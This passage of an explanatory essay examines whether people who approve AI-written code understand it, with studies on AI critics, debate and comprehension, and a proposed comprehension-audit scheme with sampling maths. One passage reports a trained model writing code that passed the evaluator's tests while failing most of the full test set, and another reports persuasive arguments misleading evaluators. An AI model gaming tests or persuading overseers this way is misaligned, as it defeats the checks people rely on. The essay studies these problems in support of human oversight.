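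p × d × L > t

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, a check finds half of the faults, and the team loses four hours to each fault it misses. The check then saves 0.10 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2 hours on average, or 12 minutes. Half an hour of careful reading takes more time than that, but a five-minute check with the same chance of success takes less. AI help that shortens the check can therefore lead a sensible reviewer to check more.

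For the payment code, the AI could give the reviewer a test that simulates a lost confirmation and shows two charges on the customer's account. She could run it and see the failure at once, as the participants saw the line go through the wall. A written explanation of the retries would be more like the list of directions, because she would have to check it against the code step by step.

The maze is an unusually favourable case. The researchers made sure that the explanation exposed every wrong suggestion, whereas an agent's summary can repeat a mistake the agent made in its code. Participants could also reject a route because it crossed a wall, even if they didn't know which exit was right. The experiment shows that people can make better use of AI help when they can check it easily, but it did not test whether they understood the maze any better.

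Making people think harder does not solve the problem by itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tried this, for example by making people wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones.

### Critics and opponents

An AI critic makes checking easier in a different way, by showing the reviewer where to look. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. Their method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also found the intended flaw about 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

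For every 10 flaws that unaided people found, assisted people reported about 15, of which roughly 10 came directly from the model and 5 were their own. Assisted people may have found fewer on their own because the model had already listed the obvious ones, or because they searched less. The rise from 10 to 15 therefore does not show that people became better at finding flaws. Testing them unaided on new summaries could show whether they had learned from the model's criticisms or become dependent on them.

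A critic can help a reviewer understand a change if it gives her a reason she can follow. For example, the comment "This retry creates a new identifier, so the bank can't recognise it as a repeat" gives her an explanation she can use again. The comment "Possible duplicate charge on line 1" may be enough for her to stop the change, but she has to work out the reason herself.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a format in which two language models argue for different answers over several rounds and a judge decides between them. In that study, more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers, whereas more persuasive arguments misled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because those evaluators heard only one side, while in a debate the opponent has a reason to expose an invented quotation.

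Bansal and colleagues saw a hint of the same benefit in a pilot study. People judging beer reviews were less inclined to follow the AI's mistakes when they saw highlighted evidence for both possible verdicts than when they saw only the evidence for the AI's answer. But in the main experiment, showing both sides did not make people more accurate overall.

The judges in the debate experiment could not read the whole story they were asked about. This makes debate promising for work too long or too specialised for the reviewer, but it also makes correct verdicts poor evidence of understanding. A judge may choose the right answer because one debater caught the other in a contradiction, and still know little about the story. Similarly, a reviewer who follows two AI models debating the payment code could conclude that it is faulty without being able to say when it charges the customer twice.

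### Taking the help away

These experiments scored people's decisions or the flaws they found. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension. Twenty computer science students each read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines. For half of the programs, they could ask Google's Gemini anything. They then answered four questions about each program without Gemini, with the code still on the screen but little time to reread it.

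The students averaged 3.22 out of 4 after reading with AI and 3.23 after reading without it. The quiz was too easy to reveal much, so the similar scores don't show that the help was useless. Students got full marks on half of the AI-assisted programs and 58% of the others. A rough calculation that treats every quiz as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the experiment could have missed an AI effect of nearly a tenth of the maximum score in either direction.

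The researchers also measured how hard the students were working. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when a task demands more of their attention. Reaction times were 11.2% longer for the AI-assisted programs, even after the researchers removed the periods when students were typing. The students' ratings of workload and difficulty did not clearly change, so they may not have noticed the extra effort.

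Reaction times were still 6.9% longer during the quiz, which students took without the AI. White and colleagues think the AI had made it harder for students to build a mental picture of the code, so they had more to do when they answered alone. That is possible, but the quiz scores don't support it, and the students may have been more tired after managing a conversation as well as reading. The researchers also note that a heavier workload can be a sign of deeper engagement.

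Most students treated the AI's explanation as a guide and checked it against the code, but about a quarter relied on it instead of reading the code. An average can hide such differences, as it did in Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers learning a new library. The student sample is too small to tell whether those who didn't read the code understood less.

White and colleagues gave students an unaided test but did not control when Gemini was wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people judging reviews saw AI errors that the researchers knew about, but they took no unaided test. A trial with both known errors and an unaided test could show whether people who catch an AI's mistakes also understand the work better or are just more suspicious.

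A test that takes the help away for a few minutes also can't show the effects of using it for years. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues connect this irony to AI agents and argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight depends on. This worry is reasonable, but it rests largely on evidence from other tasks and kinds of automation. To test it on code review, researchers would have to follow reviewers with and without AI help for months, then have both groups review new code alone.

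### Do reviewers need to understand if the checks are reliable?

If reviewers make the right decisions, it may not matter whether they understand the work. People rely on calculators and compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) without understanding how they work. A proof checker can confirm a theorem by testing each step of its proof against the rules of logic, even if nobody has followed the argument. Software teams use automated tests similarly, though the tests only cover the cases somebody thought to include.

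Adding a person sometimes makes decisions worse. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which explanations helped people who worked with an AI, and conclude that the AI alone would have done better in every one. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anthropic's automated check also blocked far more dangerous commands than the company's paid testers did. If the purpose is to label hotel reviews or block commands of a known kind, requiring a person to understand each decision would let more mistakes through.

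But a check can only confirm the properties someone has specified. Suppose the online shop's team asks for a proof that the payment program never sends more than three requests in one run and stops as soon as the bank confirms. The proof checker will accept a correct proof of this for the original code. It will also accept one for the faulty version, which meets both conditions but can charge the customer twice because it creates a new identifier for each attempt.

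The team could require all requests in one run to carry the same identifier. That would rule out the faulty version, but the server could still crash and run the program again with a new identifier. The team wants to ensure that no order ever leads to more than one charge. For a machine to check this, somebody has to specify what happens in a crash and how the bank treats identifiers. With that specification, the checker would reject even the original five lines, which many careful readers would have approved. So the manager is right that a good check can be better than a human reader, but someone who understands payments has to write it.

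Tests also become less informative when the model writing the code learns to pass them. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easier to find because the code was more clearly organised. An evaluator who relied only on her own tests would have preferred the worse program.

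Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that writing code by hand used to test understanding, because a programmer who didn't understand the existing code usually couldn't change it successfully. When an AI writes a change that passes the automated checks, nothing comparable tests the person who approves it. Programmers could always copy code they didn't understand, so the test was never strict. But his point explains why passing checks can give a team good evidence about the code while giving almost no evidence that the reviewer understands it.

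AI reviewers can also miss faults because they misunderstand the same things as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose 100 changes are faulty, 40 of them because of a misunderstanding the AI author and the AI reviewer share. The reviewer catches 95% of the other 60 but none of these 40, so 43 faults get through. A second copy of the reviewer might catch the other 3, but the 40 would still get through. A person who catches only 30% of both kinds of fault would find about 13 of the 43.

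Bansal and colleagues also note, more generally, that a less accurate partner can still be valuable if its errors are independent. The person in this example helps only if she judges the code for herself. If she starts from the AI's summary, she may adopt its misunderstanding, and if she makes every mistake the AI makes, she adds nothing. In a trial, researchers can look at the changes the AI got wrong and measure whether people catch the faults it missed.

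Work can still be flawed when an AI critic finds nothing wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models to write summaries and criticise them, so that the critic could recognise any mistake the writer could. This does little to catch mistakes that the model doesn't recognise in either role. Their measurements also suggest that even large models can leave relevant knowledge about a flaw out of their criticisms.

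How much a reviewer needs to understand therefore depends on how well the team can specify what it wants. A reviewer can check that a program has sorted a list of names by confirming that the names are in order and that none has been lost, added or changed. If the team cares only about the result, the reviewer doesn't need to understand the sorting method. A payment system is harder to specify because its requirements depend on banks, crashes and customers, and the team may discover some of them only when something goes wrong. A checker could spare the team from reading each change to the loop, but someone on the team would still have to know why the specification mentions crashes and notice when the bank changes how long it keeps an identifier.

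## How could an organisation test understanding on a sample of its work?

An organisation could examine a few pieces of work thoroughly and use the results to judge how well its staff understand the rest. The online shop can't question everyone who approves a change, because questioning them would take longer than the reviews. Constant checks could also cause approval fatigue, a risk that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes.

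Bodkin and colleagues propose such examinations, which they call comprehension audits, for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work. If those people didn't understand it, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on it. Nobody has piloted the idea yet.

### From selection to appeal

The auditors examine one "contribution" at a time. A contribution is a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a change to how it trains a model. It may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

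The auditors are technical experts who first learn the company's systems, much as a new employee would, and follow its code, experiments and release plans. They choose some contributions to audit at random, and others because the work is important or new, or because a sign such as a fall in review comments suggests inattention. They study the code and records before telling the people who did the work about the audit. If this preparation reassures them, they can skip the meeting and report why, unless the contribution was chosen at random.

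The auditors then call a meeting on notice too short for the team to learn what it should already know. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can summon anyone else who played a material part. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors can use AI assistants to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. *What Does the Credential Still Certify?* (2026), a paper on education, gives the reason for such a rule: a credential can't certify a human ability if its holder may delegate that ability without limit. Contributors must also say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what the contributors understood when they accepted the work.

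The required depth of understanding depends on the subject:

| Depth | Subjects | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team worked and made decisions | A thorough grasp |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models | No more than the industry already knows |

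The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A pass requires an adequate answer to each question from at least one team member. A gap in a minor component leads to a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing it. One critical gap results in a failure, even if the team answered everything else well.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If failures recur, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases.

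Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If they still disagree, they or their managers can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study more before a second one. The pause continues during the appeal, so wrongly failing a team could delay a release until the board decides.

### How many audits are enough?

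Let p be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − p, so n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors will therefore see at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99%. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding a failure, and the auditors need 90 to reach 99%. To find the number for any chance of detection c, rearrange the formula:

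n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget, since their main worry is a widespread loss of understanding.

These numbers apply when auditors choose contributions at random and the outcome of one audit doesn't affect the chances in the next. Suppose four teams do equal amounts of work, and one of them understands none of its own. If the auditors pick 17 contributions at random from the whole company, they have a 99% chance of including some of that team's work and finding a failure. If they save time by choosing one team at random and taking all 17 contributions from it, that chance drops to 25%.

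The formula also assumes that auditors always notice when a team doesn't understand its work. If they notice only half of the time, they will measure a true failure rate of 25% as about 12.5%. The chance that 17 audits will reveal a failure then falls to about 90%, and the auditors need 35 audits to reach 99%. Auditors may also wrongly fail teams that do understand their work. If they do this to 5% of such teams, they have a 58% chance of failing at least one team in 17 audits, even if every team in the company understands its work. A single failure is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but weak evidence of a general decline.

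Passing every audit in a small sample doesn't show that failures are rare. If 16% of the company's work would fail, 17 random audits still have about a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. A company that passes all 17 can be fairly confident that its failure rate isn't much higher than 16%, but there could easily be one contribution in ten that nobody understands.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single disastrous misunderstanding. If one contribution in 1,000 is dangerous and nobody understands it, 90 random audits have a 9% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore also deliberately choose the most important work to audit. They can use warning signs to select work too. If the work they select this way fails 15% of the time, compared with a company average of 5%, 29 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. But these targeted audits will overstate the company's failure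 rate, so Bodkin and colleagues want companies to report the random audits separately.

### Where to set the pass mark

The formula assumes that each contribution either fails or doesn't, but somebody has to decide how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, argue that each job requires a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, they say, people can still approve an AI's work but can no longer govern it.

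They divide the minimum into three abilities. A person must be able to check an output for more than plausibility, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, so an average score would be misleading. A payments engineer who scores 90 out of 100 on the first two and 30 on the third averages 70, but she may still let a broken system run because she doesn't see that it is beyond what she can handle. In the comprehension audit, too, one critical gap can outweigh good answers elsewhere. Its questions cover the third ability only indirectly, by asking how the team dealt with unexpected results.

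Lin and colleagues think that oversight tends to collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually. While the AI works well, it makes up for whatever people have forgotten, so the loss shows only when something unusual happens and they have to work out the cause. More reliable AI could even hide the problem for longer. This explains why a company might discover the loss suddenly, but it doesn't show that a sharp line separates enough understanding from too little, and theirs is a position paper that reports no measurement of one. A team might know enough to deal with a bank that stops responding but not with a server that crashes halfway through a payment. Setting the pass mark means deciding which of these failures the team must be able to handle.

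The paper suggests how to make that decision. For each job, the organisation would write down what people must still understand, how to check that understanding without AI help, and what would go wrong if they lost it. For software, the checks include explaining a program's assumptions, diagnosing a bug the tester has planted, and tracing the cause of a past incident.

Bodkin and colleagues give two fictional examples to show what they would pass and what they would fail. In the first, a team has built a tool that trains many versions of a model and sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well and says that the tool ignores any training run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a teammate finds that the tool instead gives an unfinished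 run the median score of the finished runs on any test it missed. An unfinished run could therefore rank above some finished ones, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails because it was wrong about a part of the tool that matters for safety.

In the second example, an engineer gets a strange result on one test, repeats the test on a different machine with a new random seed, and reports the second result. She can list three possible causes but doesn't know which is right. When the auditor asks her to justify discarding the first result, she admits that she can't. The auditor passes her but recommends that she be more rigorous, because Bodkin and colleagues distinguish poor scientific judgement from a failure to understand. This distinction gives engineers a reason to admit mistakes, but it is hard to apply. An engineer who thinks that one normal result explains away an abnormal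 one may have misunderstood what the test can show, and another auditor could reasonably have failed her.

A pilot would need to show that auditors agree in such cases. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that two auditors grade each contribution separately, with a target of matching grades on at least 90% of subjects. This target is too easy if most grades are passes, since two auditors who each passed 95% of subjects at random would agree that often by chance. The pilot should instead use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

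If the pilot finds no gaps, either the staff understand their work or the audits don't detect gaps, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot couldn't show which. The auditors could reduce this uncertainty by questioning a few volunteers about work they had only skimmed. If the volunteers passed too, a pass would be very weak evidence of understanding.

### Checks built into code review

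Software practitioners have proposed "comprehension gates", which test understanding before a change goes in. Tavantzis and colleagues found this proposal, along with smaller changes and written records of design decisions, in a review of 76 blog posts, articles and online discussions about teams no longer understanding their own software. The online shop could add such a gate to code review by requiring the reviewer to explain, before she approves a change to the payment code, what happens if the bank's confirmation gets lost.

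A gate can cover every change and stop a misunderstanding before it causes harm, whereas an audit comes after the team has accepted the work. But the time a gate takes grows with the number of changes. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the average developer was opening about 44 pull requests a month, so a gate of five minutes per pull request would take each developer nearly four hours a month.

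Lin and colleagues expect reviewers to answer routine prompts with stock phrases, especially when managers reward speed. They recommend using prompts selectively and tying them to the particular task. The shop could ask its question only when a change affects payments, and check other changes through occasional audits.

Some developers doubt that people need to understand all the code. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. They describe an emerging alternative in which a team keeps the specifications and tests it would need to rebuild the software on demand. Auditors of such a team should ask about the specifications and tests instead of the code, which might be a much smaller task.

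### Examinations and laws that already exist

People in some professions already have to prove what they know. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021) governs how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines applicants for a licence to operate a reactor. The regulations (reproduced by FindLaw) require both written examinations and operating tests.

A comprehension audit is meant to test whether a reviewer read a particular change. A licence shows only that she was competent when she took the examination. But a lenient auditor is harder to spot than a lenient examiner, because each audit concerns a different piece of work, while examiners can set candidates similar questions and compare their answers.

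Nuclear operators are responsible for machines whose principles scientists understand well, while nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues give this as their reason for asking so little about the inner workings of models. This is fair to the engineers, but it also means a team can pass without being able to predict how the model it trained will behave.

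The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring understanding, but Article 14 only requires designers to make high-risk systems understandable to the people who oversee them. A company could comply without testing whether those people understand the systems.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the original deadline for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the deadline for these systems to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that edits an online shop's code would probably not count as high-risk.

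### Cramming and coached answers

Nobody knows whether comprehension audits would work against people who are trying to pass them. A team could study its own code the night before, or ask an AI to predict the auditors' questions and write answers. Short notice limits the first tactic, and follow-up questions make the second harder. In the fictional training tool case, the leader's prepared account was fine until the auditor asked to see the code. Both measures are sensible, but only real audits can show how much a motivated team can learn in the time available.

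Cramming for an audit harms the measurement more than it harms understanding. An engineer who learns how the payment code works the night before knows it the next day, which helps the organisation. But she approved the change without that knowledge, and probably approved others in the same way. If half of the teams that would have failed cram successfully, the sample undercounts failures as much as if the auditors had missed half of them.

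Auditors are supposed to credit people only for what they knew when they accepted the work, and to look for evidence in records from that time. This is difficult when an agent can write a convincing design document in seconds. This rule could also hurt honest people who understood their work months ago but have since forgotten some of it, so auditors should let them look at the code before answering.

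Over time, staff may learn what auditors tend to ask and stop thinking about anything else. Bodkin and colleagues propose letting auditors depart from their agenda and bringing in new auditors from time to time. They also want companies to publish common themes from past audits, which would help other teams improve but could let them rehearse their answers. Auditors could publish the themes and keep the specific cases secret.

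The prospect of an audit may itself make people more careful. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. The experiment long predates AI agents, but because of it this claim has more support than most of the others. The effect may depend on how likely an audit is. If a company completes 500 contributions in a quarter and audits 17 at random, a team responsible for five of them has about a 16% chance of being audited. That may be enough to make the team careful if failing the audit stops a release, but a team under pressure could take the risk.

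### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor whose income or access depends on a company has a reason not to fail it just before a release. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a law that requires outside audits and prevents companies from choosing their auditors. Until then, they rely on a review board and rules against conflicts of interest. They admit that few organisations have the expertise to do these audits, and that those organisations may be unwilling to report failures because they depend on a handful of AI companies for work.

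The NRC lets nuclear power plants prepare, supervise and grade the written licensing examinations themselves if they follow its guidance, and it evaluates the examinations that plants prepare. As a similar compromise, an AI company could run most of its own audits while an outside body repeated some of them. If the outside body failed many teams that the company had passed, the company's grades could no longer be trusted.

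OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Auditors would need this access to test what staff understand, but neither promise includes such testing.

### Blame and cost

Engineers could be blamed for work that nobody gave them time to understand. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", where a person is held responsible for a system they can't control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the contributors are jointly responsible, that an executive has to correct any failure, and that the company must not punish anyone for a poor answer. A company would find it hard not to punish an engineer whose answer had stopped a major release, and no company has yet faced that situation.

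Lin and colleagues argue that if a job makes it impossible to understand the AI's work, responsibility should move to whoever designed the job. The organisation can then redesign the work, narrow what the person has to oversee or give the task to people who can do it. A manager who gives a reviewer fifty pull requests a day would be responsible for the result. Moving responsibility this way gives companies a stronger reason to fix the workload than telling reviewers to concentrate would.

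Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months. That is roughly 1,000 hours of their time, or 45 per audit, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. At this pace, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take two auditors nearly a year.

These estimates leave out the extra time teams will spend understanding all their work if the audits work, which could be the largest cost. Teams will spend that time because they can't know which piece the auditors will choose. The audits are meant to have this effect, but a company racing its competitors will notice the extra time. Bodkin and colleagues expect such companies to try to weaken the audits, and think the best protection is a rule that binds all the competing companies.

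### Understanding spread over a team

Perhaps no single engineer understands the whole of a large system, or needs to. Tavantzis and colleagues say that gaps in one person's knowledge become a problem only when nobody else on the team covers them. Comprehension audits likewise let different people answer different questions.

A team can know every part of a system and still miss how the parts fit together. At the online shop, one developer may know that the bank recognises a repeated payment by its identifier, and another that the server runs an unfinished order again after a crash. Each can answer every question about their own part, but nobody will foresee the double charge unless someone puts the two facts together. An auditor should therefore ask some questions that no one can answer from a single part of the system, and find out whether the developers discussed the problem before they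 approved the code.

A pass also doesn't show how many people understand each part. Suppose a system has five parts, each understood by only one person, with a different person for each part. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, the team has a 41% chance of losing its only expert on at least one part (1 − 0.9⁵). If the remaining staff want to keep building on an important system, Bodkin and colleagues would give them about two months to learn what a departed colleague knew. To prepare for departures, the auditor could ask the expert on each part to stay silent while somebody else answers.
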